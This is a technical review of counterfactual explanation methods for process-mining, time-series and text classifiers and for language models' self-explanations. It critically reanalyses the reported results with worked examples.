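*Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* presents REVISED+, which adapts REVISE, a gradient search in an autoencoder's latent space, to event sequences. The training data excludes the event that reveals the outcome, which avoids answers like "offer accepted".

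They also add an artificial event to mark the end of each trace. When the decoder turns a latent point into a sequence, the program ignores everything after the first end marker. A move in the latent space can therefore shorten or lengthen the trace.

The method uses rules both to train the autoencoder and to search for counterfactuals. A mining program first finds patterns that hold in every trace of the log, for example that each hospital case starts with registration in the emergency department. The autoencoder's training loss penalises violations of these patterns. The program then finds patterns that hold in every trace with the desired outcome but not in every trace without it. The counterfactual search penalises violations of these, and saves a candidate only if the model predicts the desired outcome and the candidate follows all the patterns for that outcome.

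The study tested the method with and without the rules on nine logs. Five of them, from BPIC 2015, record building permits in different municipalities. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that violated no rule.

| Log | Without rules in the losses | With rules in the losses |
|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012 | 0% | 35% |
| BPIC 2015, municipality 1 | 48% | 46% |
| BPIC 2015, municipality 2 | 89% | 73% |
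| BPIC 2015, municipality 3 | 62% | 51% |
| BPIC 2015, municipality 4 | 16% | 31% |
| BPIC 2015, municipality 5 | 29% | 28% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 61% | 68% |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 94% | 98% |
| Sepsis, version 3 | 0% | 5% |

The published averages are 44 per cent without rules and 56 per cent with them, but the nine figures for the version with rules average only 48 per cent. Almost all of the gain from 44 to 48 per cent comes from BPIC 2012. On the other eight logs, both versions average 50 per cent. A penalty in the loss discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and in this test it didn't reduce them consistently.

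The rules hardly changed how far the counterfactuals are from the original traces. On the seven logs where both versions have results, the average edit distances are 30.3 and 30.8, both very high for traces that often have about 40 events. The study reports that the more plausible counterfactuals are further from the original, with the average rising from 24 to 31, but the first average counts two logs without any plausible counterfactuals as zero.

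Only about 2 per cent of the search's iterations produced a counterfactual on BPIC 2012, and fewer than 1 per cent did on the third sepsis version. The developers found that the search works badly, and often finds nothing, if the autoencoder hasn't learned the rules well.

For one patient in the sepsis log, the model predicted intensive care, and the search returned eight counterfactuals, each 7 to 10 edits from the original. All eight have one admission to a normal ward instead of two, and the first blood tests come before the intravenous fluids instead of after. In the study, no doctors assessed whether either change makes medical sense. The study's suggestion that the counterfactuals may point to more frequent measurements of two blood values, CRP and leucocytes, is doubtful, because only four contain more than the original's ten such measurements. Two have the same number and two have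 fewer.

### Searching only among permitted traces

Buliga and colleagues (2025) guarantee that new traces obey the rules by restricting the genetic algorithm's changes. They write each rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The estate agency's rule that a manual check may only follow an automatic one becomes

$$(\neg\,\text{manual check})\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{automatic check}$$

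The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". No manual check may happen until an automatic check has happened, and an automatic check must happen at some point.

A program can turn this rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the events one by one and is always in one of a fixed number of states. This automaton has three states and starts in "waiting". It moves to "checked" if an automatic check comes before any manual check, or to "violated" if a manual check comes first, and then stays in that state for the rest of the trace. A trace obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "checked".

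The original negotiation has eight events. Crossover copies the two checks from it and fills the other positions from the parent traces, except where a parent has a check in that position. Mutation then follows one of two strategies. The simpler one only exchanges activities that the rule doesn't mention. The other, called Online, allows any replacement that leads the automaton to the same next state:

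| Position | Event | State afterwards | Replacements under Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apply | waiting | anything except the two checks |
| 2 | automatic check | checked | none |
| 3 | manual check | checked | any activity |
| 4 to 8 | phone, accept, offer, phone, book | checked | any activity |

For each position, the program also considers only activities that occur there in the log. Online can remove the manual check, which the simpler strategy can't. Neither strategy can produce a violation, because the automaton passes through the same states as before and ends in "checked".

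But this condition also excludes traces that obey the rule. The rule would allow an automatic check in position 1, but Online rejects it because the automaton would reach "checked" one event too early. The effect is more serious for the agency's communication rule. The first of the negotiation's two phone calls moves the automaton into a state that only a phone call can reach, so the algorithm can never replace both calls with text messages, although the rule permits this.

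Bob has the same problem. If his bank sends at most one reminder per case, the automaton must have a separate state for cases where a reminder has already been sent. Only a reminder can lead to that state, so neither strategy can remove Bob's reminder, even though a trace without one satisfies the rule and is what he needs.

In an earlier version by Buliga and colleagues (2024), the crossover step also copies Bob's reminder into every new trace. The mutation step, as printed, could still replace the reminder, but it could also replace "submit documents" and so break the rule that "submit documents" must directly follow "create application". The 2025 method prevents mutations from breaking such rules.

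For the 2025 tests, Buliga and colleagues used one artificial log and two logs of loan applications, with 15 test cases in each setting. The effect of the restrictions was largest on BPIC 2017, a later log from the same bank as BPIC 2012, when the rules mentioned half of all activities:

| Search | Share of positions changed | Diversity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard genetic algorithm | 60% | 0.61 | 288 seconds |
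| Mutation repeated until the trace obeys the rules | 17% | 0.18 | 566 seconds |
| Simpler strategy | 9% | 0.11 | 261 seconds |
| Online | 18% | 0.19 | 463 seconds |

The restricted searches produce counterfactuals much closer to the original, partly because they copy many of its events without considering alternatives. When only a tenth of the activities appeared in the rules, the simpler strategy changed 44 per cent of the positions and the standard algorithm 59 per cent. The copying also makes the restricted searches' counterfactuals very similar to one another, so they have low diversity, which is the average share of positions in which two counterfactuals for the same case differ.

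These methods also need someone to supply the rules. For the 2024 experiments, Buliga and colleagues had no official description of the processes, so they extracted rules from the logs. For most logs, a rule had to hold in at least 90 per cent of the traces, and they discarded the traces that broke it. Up to a tenth of the real cases could therefore contradict a rule that the search enforces. Such a rule may describe only what usually happens, and so rule out the exceptional counterfactual that a customer needs.

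### An exact search when the model is an automaton

If the prediction model is itself a finite automaton, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by edit distance and prove that no closer one exists. Suppose a model rejects every application with a reminder and approves all others. It needs only two states, "no reminder" and "reminder". For each part of Bob's trace, the program records the fewest edits that lead to each state:

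| Events of the original read so far | Fewest edits to reach "no reminder" | Fewest edits to reach "reminder" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| create application | 0 | 1 |
| … receive reminder | 1 | 0 |
| … provide missing information | 1 | 0 |
| … review application | 1 | 0 |

From each cell the program can keep the next event, which adds nothing to the edit count, or it can delete that event, replace it or insert another, each of which adds 1. Finding the fewest edits is then a shortest-path problem. The last row shows that one edit is enough for approval, and following the path back gives Bob's trace without the reminder.

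Replacing the reminder with a second "provide missing information" also takes one edit. If the bank allows this activity only once, the program can add that rule by building a second automaton and tracking the states of both. Unlike the restricted genetic algorithm, the program can move between any permitted traces, so it can delete the reminder or replace two phone calls with two text messages.

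The search is fast if the automaton is small. For a trace of $n$ events and an automaton with $s$ states and $m$ activities, the search covers $(n+1)s$ cells, with about $2m+2$ moves from each. With 152 events, 251 activities and 10 states, that is around 770,000 moves, which a computer can check in seconds. But the number of states can grow quickly. A model that depends on whether each of 20 activities has occurred may need about a million states, and adding rules multiplies that number. Buliga and colleagues note that the automaton for a single rule can, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, although it is often much smaller.

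The larger obstacle is that most of the models in these studies are neural networks or large collections of decision trees. An LSTM's state is a list of decimal numbers, so this method can't search it directly. A program could train a small automaton to imitate the LSTM and search that instead, but it would have to test each counterfactual it finds on the LSTM, and the proof that no closer one exists would apply only to the automaton.

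### Can a counterfactual miss the cause?

Even the nearest counterfactual may not identify what caused an outcome. Yaacov and colleagues give two medical examples. In the first, a road accident causes a head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have killed the patient. A counterfactual that removes both injuries doesn't show that either one alone was enough to kill. In the second, a patient dies from an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion, but would otherwise have died from too much potassium in the blood. Removing the reaction therefore doesn't prevent the death, although the reaction caused it.

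They propose using the theory of actual causality instead. A set of events $X$ is a cause if changing it would change the outcome, possibly while holding some other events $W$ at their actual values, and if no smaller part of $X$ would do. Each event in $X$ then has a degree of responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{|X|+|W|}$$

for the smallest such combination, where $|X|$ and $|W|$ are the numbers of events.

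In the road accident, either injury alone would have killed the patient, so changing one isn't enough. $X$ therefore contains both injuries, $W$ is empty, and each injury has a responsibility of 1/2. If only the combination had been fatal, changing either injury would have been enough, and each would have a responsibility of 1. But the nearest counterfactual contains the same information, because it changes two events in the first case and one in the second.

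The transfusion is a stronger objection. The theory can hold the potassium level at its actual, harmless value, and the patient would then survive without the reaction, so the reaction counts as a cause. But the algorithm that Yaacov and colleagues tested always leaves $W$ empty to avoid impossible traces. It can still identify the reaction if its data include a transfused patient who had neither complication and survived. A counterfactual search could also use that patient's trace.

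The algorithm itself works with traces that the process could plausibly produce:

1. An LSTM that has learned to continue traces generates 100 traces similar to the original. The program adds them to the training traces.
2. The prediction model labels all the traces.
3. For each trace with a different prediction, the program finds the shortest beginning after which every trace in the collection has that prediction.
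4. The events in which this beginning differs from the original become a candidate cause. The program drops the candidate if it finds a smaller part of it that also changes the prediction.

This handles Bob's deletion well. If every trace that starts with "create application, provide missing information" gets a loan offer, the program only needs to compare the first two events. It identifies the reminder as the cause, even though deleting it also moves the two later events. However, if the collection happens to contain no trace with this beginning that ends in a rejection, the program may treat the offer as certain when it isn't.

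Yaacov and colleagues compared how stable and short their method's explanations were with those from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions for random variations of the input. For a neural network on the hospital log with the longest traces, their explanations contained 2 per cent of the events on average, compared with 24 per cent for LIME, but took almost ten minutes instead of half a minute. SHAP finished for the neural network on ten datasets, and its explanations were shorter than theirs on four of them. They didn't test any counterfactual method, so the experiment can't show whether their method finds causes that counterfactuals miss.

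## Do text and time series classifiers show the same failures?

Heart-rate recordings and film reviews are both ordered, like event traces. A recording consists of numbers that can change by small amounts, while a review consists of discrete words and can have any length. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of order from the effect of discreteness.

### Time series: order without categories

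Wachter's method needs few changes for time series. It treats every reading as a numerical feature and adjusts all of them by gradient descent, and nothing needs rounding at the end. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys counterfactual methods for time series classifiers and rates the validity of such searches as high. Many of the studies it covers report success rates near 100 per cent, although some count only cases where a counterfactual was found.

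The resulting counterfactuals are often hard to use. In Schlegel and Seidl's tests, unconstrained searches could make tiny changes to more than 70 per cent of the time points, while evolutionary methods altered as little as 10 per cent. Gradient searches can also add small ripples that no real sensor would record. In an example based on FordA, a dataset of automotive sensor readings, a gradient search changes the predicted class by shifting almost the whole series slightly downwards, so an engineer learns little about which part of the recording mattered.

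The distance term is largely responsible. Suppose a series has 100 readings, adding 1 to any reading raises the logit by 0.1, and the logit has to rise by 1. The last column shows a smoothness penalty, the sum of the squared differences between changes to neighbouring readings.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 readings by 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
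| 10 neighbouring readings by 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 isolated readings by 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 20 |

Euclidean distance favours spreading the change over the whole series. Neither distance distinguishes changes to neighbouring readings from changes to isolated ones, because shuffling the readings would not affect either distance. A smoothness penalty prevents isolated spikes, but it also favours shifting the whole series.

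Order also causes a milder version of the problem with Bob's reminder in time series. Delaying the peak in the series 0, 4, 0, 0 by one step gives 0, 0, 4, 0, which is a Euclidean distance of 5.7 from the original. Removing the peak gives a distance of only 4, so the search favors removing it over delaying it. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series before comparing them, gives 0 for the delay and 4 for the removal. The halfway point between the original and delayed series is 0, 2, 2, 0. Unlike a half-deleted event, it consists of ordinary numbers, so it needs no rounding that could undo the step. If the series records a heartbeat, the double peak may still be implausible.

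Other methods limit where the series can change. Native Guide finds the most similar real series from another class and copies its most relevant segment into the original. In the FordA example, it replaces only one oscillation around reading 100. Segment-based methods change only short patterns typical of a class, or unusual stretches. Both approaches usually produce realistic shapes, but they can fail if the data contain no suitable neighbour or if the decision depends on a slight trend across the whole series. Evolutionary methods can also keep changes within a few segments, but may take minutes or hours per series. Schlegel and Seidl base these comparisons partly on their own judgement, so the ranking of methods is approximate.

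Order alone therefore doesn't stop gradient descent from finding valid counterfactuals, but it makes the usual distance measures unreliable for picking out the useful ones.

### Ranking word swaps by their slopes

In text, a gradient step moves a word's embedding to a point that matches no word. HotFlip, described earlier for deletions, avoids this by leaving the vectors in place and using the slopes only to rank possible replacements. If $e_a$ is the vector of the current word, $e_b$ the vector of a replacement and $s$ the model's logit for the desired class, the estimated effect of the swap is

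$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}s$$

This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the slope stays the same from the current word to the new one. For a 50-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000, one backward pass is enough to rank 1.5 million swaps.

The ranking can be wrong, however. Take the review "the film was dull", let $(u,v)$ be the vector of the last word, and let the logit for a positive review be

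$$s=-1+3u-u^2+v^2$$

"Dull" is at (0, 0), where the slopes are 3 and 0.

| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | Actual change | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loud | (3, 0) | +9 | 0 | −1 |
| pleasant | (1, 0) | +3 | +2 | 1 |
| superb | (0, 2) | 0 | +4 | 3 |

The estimate ranks the three words in reverse order. Because it can be wrong like this, programs check the highest-ranked candidates by running the model on them. Here, that check would reject "loud" and accept "pleasant", but a program that tested only the top two would never try "superb".

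When one swap isn't enough, methods often use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best edited texts, adds one more swap to each, and repeats. HotFlip scores a combination by adding up the estimates for its swaps, so it can't detect two swaps that work only together.

Pope and Fern (2021) show in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* that HotFlip's failure rate depends heavily on its search settings. They let each method change at most 15 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words). With a beam of 10 texts, HotFlip failed on 37 per cent of short film reviews for a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. They then widened the beam to 100 and required the edits to each text to affect different positions. Failures fell to 7 per cent, while the average number of model calls rose from 65 to 305 per review. Both versions ranked swaps by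 gradients, so most of the original failures came from searching too narrowly.

### CLOSS

Pope and Fern's own method, CLOSS, combines gradient descent on the word vectors with a search over real words:

1. Gradient descent moves the word vectors towards the desired class for 30 steps. The loss also includes the sum of the absolute changes in the vectors, which favours leaving most words unchanged.
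2. After each step, a language model takes the moved vectors as input and proposes a new word for every position. This gives 30 candidates per position.
3. The program selects the positions where the slopes suggest that a change would matter most, and estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others.
4. A beam search builds the counterfactual from the best candidates and stops as soon as the classifier gives the desired output.

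The second step replaces the nearest-vector search, which could turn Bob's reminder into "cancel application". The language model uses the surrounding words, so its suggestions are more likely to fit the sentence.

The third step measures each swap's contribution with Shapley values, as SHAP does for features. Suppose there are four possible swaps at different positions, and only the first and second together raise the score, by 0.6. All four look useless when tested one at a time, so CLOSS tests combinations of a fixed size, here pairs. A swap's value is the average gain of the pairs that contain it minus the average gain of the pairs that don't. The first swap gets 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, as does the second, while the other two get 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. With real texts, CLOSS tests only a sample of the combinations, about 300 with the default settings.

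Pope and Fern removed parts of CLOSS to see what each contributed. They used film reviews and QNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. The table shows the share of inputs for which each version failed to change the classifier's decision.

| Version | Reviews, RoBERTa | Reviews, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
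| No Shapley values | 9.4% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No retraining of the language model's output layer | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| No retraining and no gradient descent on vectors | 7.3% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| HotFlip with the wider beam | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Pope and Fern conclude that optimising the vectors by gradient descent improves the success rate. But the version without this step also lacks the retrained output layer, so it is fairer to compare the third and fourth rows. There, gradient descent lowers the failure rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, and in one case raises it by 0.7 points. It may help more when combined with retraining, but they didn't test retraining alone. Removing gradient descent also made the text more natural, as measured by how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict the words.

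HotFlip with the wider beam failed less often than CLOSS on QNLI, but CLOSS changed fewer words and produced more natural text on both datasets. In a comparison of 100 reviews, human judges gave CLOSS an average rank of 1.54 for grammar and HotFlip 2.50, where 1 is best.

CLOSS can only replace words, not delete them. It sometimes turned a phrase that expressed an opinion into meaningless fragments, which Pope and Fern suggest may have served as a substitute for deleting it.

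### Searching over complete texts

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) presents TCE-SEARCH, which can also insert and delete words. It doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so it works with random forests as well as neural networks. TCE-SEARCH uses a language model to propose words to replace or insert, and also tries words typical of the desired class. One of its counterfactuals changes "never dull" to "never entertaining".

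The program chooses which text to edit next by the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\,g+w\,h$$

Here $g$ is the distance from the original text, and $h$ is how far the classifier's probability for the desired class falls below the required probability, divided by the required probability. If the required probability is 0.5 and the current one is 0.2, $h$ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The first search uses $w=1$, so it depends only on $h$. Each later search halves $w$, which gives more weight to closeness, and the program keeps the closest valid text found so far.

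TCE-SEARCH starts with the nearest training text that the classifier assigns to the desired class, so it always returns a valid counterfactual if such a text exists. The search therefore has to be judged by how much its counterfactuals differ from the original text, rather than by their validity. On single sentences, the average edit distance was 9 to 27 per cent of the original length, compared with 56 to 80 per cent for Polyjuice, a language model trained to write counterfactuals. However, TCE-SEARCH had a much larger computing budget.

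MiCE, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose the words that a language model should rewrite, was a stronger competitor. On Yelp reviews its average edit distance was 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for TCE-SEARCH, and it also made smaller edits on Amazon reviews. TCE-SEARCH made smaller edits on film review sentences, and the two were about equal on tweets about airlines. These results would fit the earlier argument that gradients help most when there are many possible changes, since customer reviews are usually longer than tweets. But MiCE also uses a different language model to write its edits, so gradients may not explain the whole difference.

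TCE-SEARCH rejects edits that make the text much less probable under a language model. Text has an advantage over event logs here, because language models have learned from vast amounts of text which word sequences are natural. A few thousand loan cases provide far less evidence about which sequences of events can occur.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can also write the whole counterfactual when prompted. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared this approach with older methods on 1,000 film review sentences and 1,000 QNLI inputs, using a BERT-based classifier. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision, and similarity is 1 minus the edit distance as a share of length.

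| Method | Validity, film reviews | Similarity, film reviews | Validity, QNLI | Similarity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 88% | 0.92 |
| CLOSS without gradient descent on vectors | 96% | 0.75 | 99% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 88% | 0.70 | 42% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked to identify key words first | 85% | 0.72 | 26% | 0.85 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote more natural text but often failed on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that finding the important words in such data may require access to the classifier's gradients. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote its text without testing it on the classifier, whereas CLOSS tests many edits. Pope and Fern had found that QNLI classifiers rely heavily on words shared by the question and the passage, so an edit that changes the meaning but keeps those words may leave the decision unchanged.

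Many newer studies ask a language model to explain its own classifications. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models in three steps. Each model classified a text, edited it to get a different, specified answer, and then classified the edited version without seeing the earlier conversation. The table gives the range for the four larger models (24 to 70 billion parameters). Validity is the share of written counterfactuals that got the specified answer. Edit distance is a percentage of the longer text's length and covers only valid counterfactuals.

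| Task | Validity | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 84–90% | 14–30% |
| Income, from a description of a person | 34–100% | 5–14% |
| Financial tweets | 75–88% | 34–51% |
| Film reviews | 92–99% | 42–72% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 23–87% | 34–40% |

The models did worst on school mathematics problems. They had to change each problem so that their own answer to it would become a specified new one, and at most 13 per cent of these counterfactuals were valid.

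The results changed considerably when the model could still see the earlier conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity on the income task rose from 67 to 99 per cent. The model may have repeated the answer it had been asked to produce. A new loan application would arrive without that conversation, so the lower figure is more relevant to an applicant.

Valid counterfactuals can also change more than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, turned small tables about income, house prices and heart disease into text. Each table had fewer than 2,000 possible rows, so they could run the model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual. OpenAI's o3 model produced valid counterfactuals every time, but they were often much further from the original input than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million,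 its answer in 46 per cent of cases was the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors.

Asking for the smallest possible change reduced average validity on the income data from 97 to 36 per cent across the seven models, because many of the edits were too small to change the prediction. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset. Changes in the wording of the classification prompt explain little of the invalidity. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings tested.

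These errors differ from DiCE's rounding failures because the language model writes complete inputs but has to predict where its own decision would change. A program could remove some unnecessary changes by testing the counterfactual and then undoing its edits one at a time. For the house, it could restore the original number of floors, run the model again, and keep that number if the prediction stayed above $1.5 million. This wouldn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual.

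Larger models write valid counterfactuals more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. With a simple prompt, the smallest Llama model's counterfactuals changed its own prediction for 3 per cent of the reviews, compared with 82 per cent for the largest Llama model and 94 per cent for the largest Qwen model. On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

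Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the important words before editing the text. This usually kept the counterfactual closer to the original. They report that it made the models less likely to change their own predictions, but the success rate was higher than with the simple prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and lower in 9. The three largest Qwen models did worse on both datasets, while the largest Llama model did better on reviews and about the same on sentence pairs.

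This study appeared in September 2026 but tested models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so its results may understate what the best current models can do. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related task. It compares each model's answer to a question that includes a user's suggestion with four answers to the same question without the suggestion. It then checks whether the model correctly reports relying on the suggestion. Writing a counterfactual is harder in one respect, because the model must also work out how large a change would reverse its answer.
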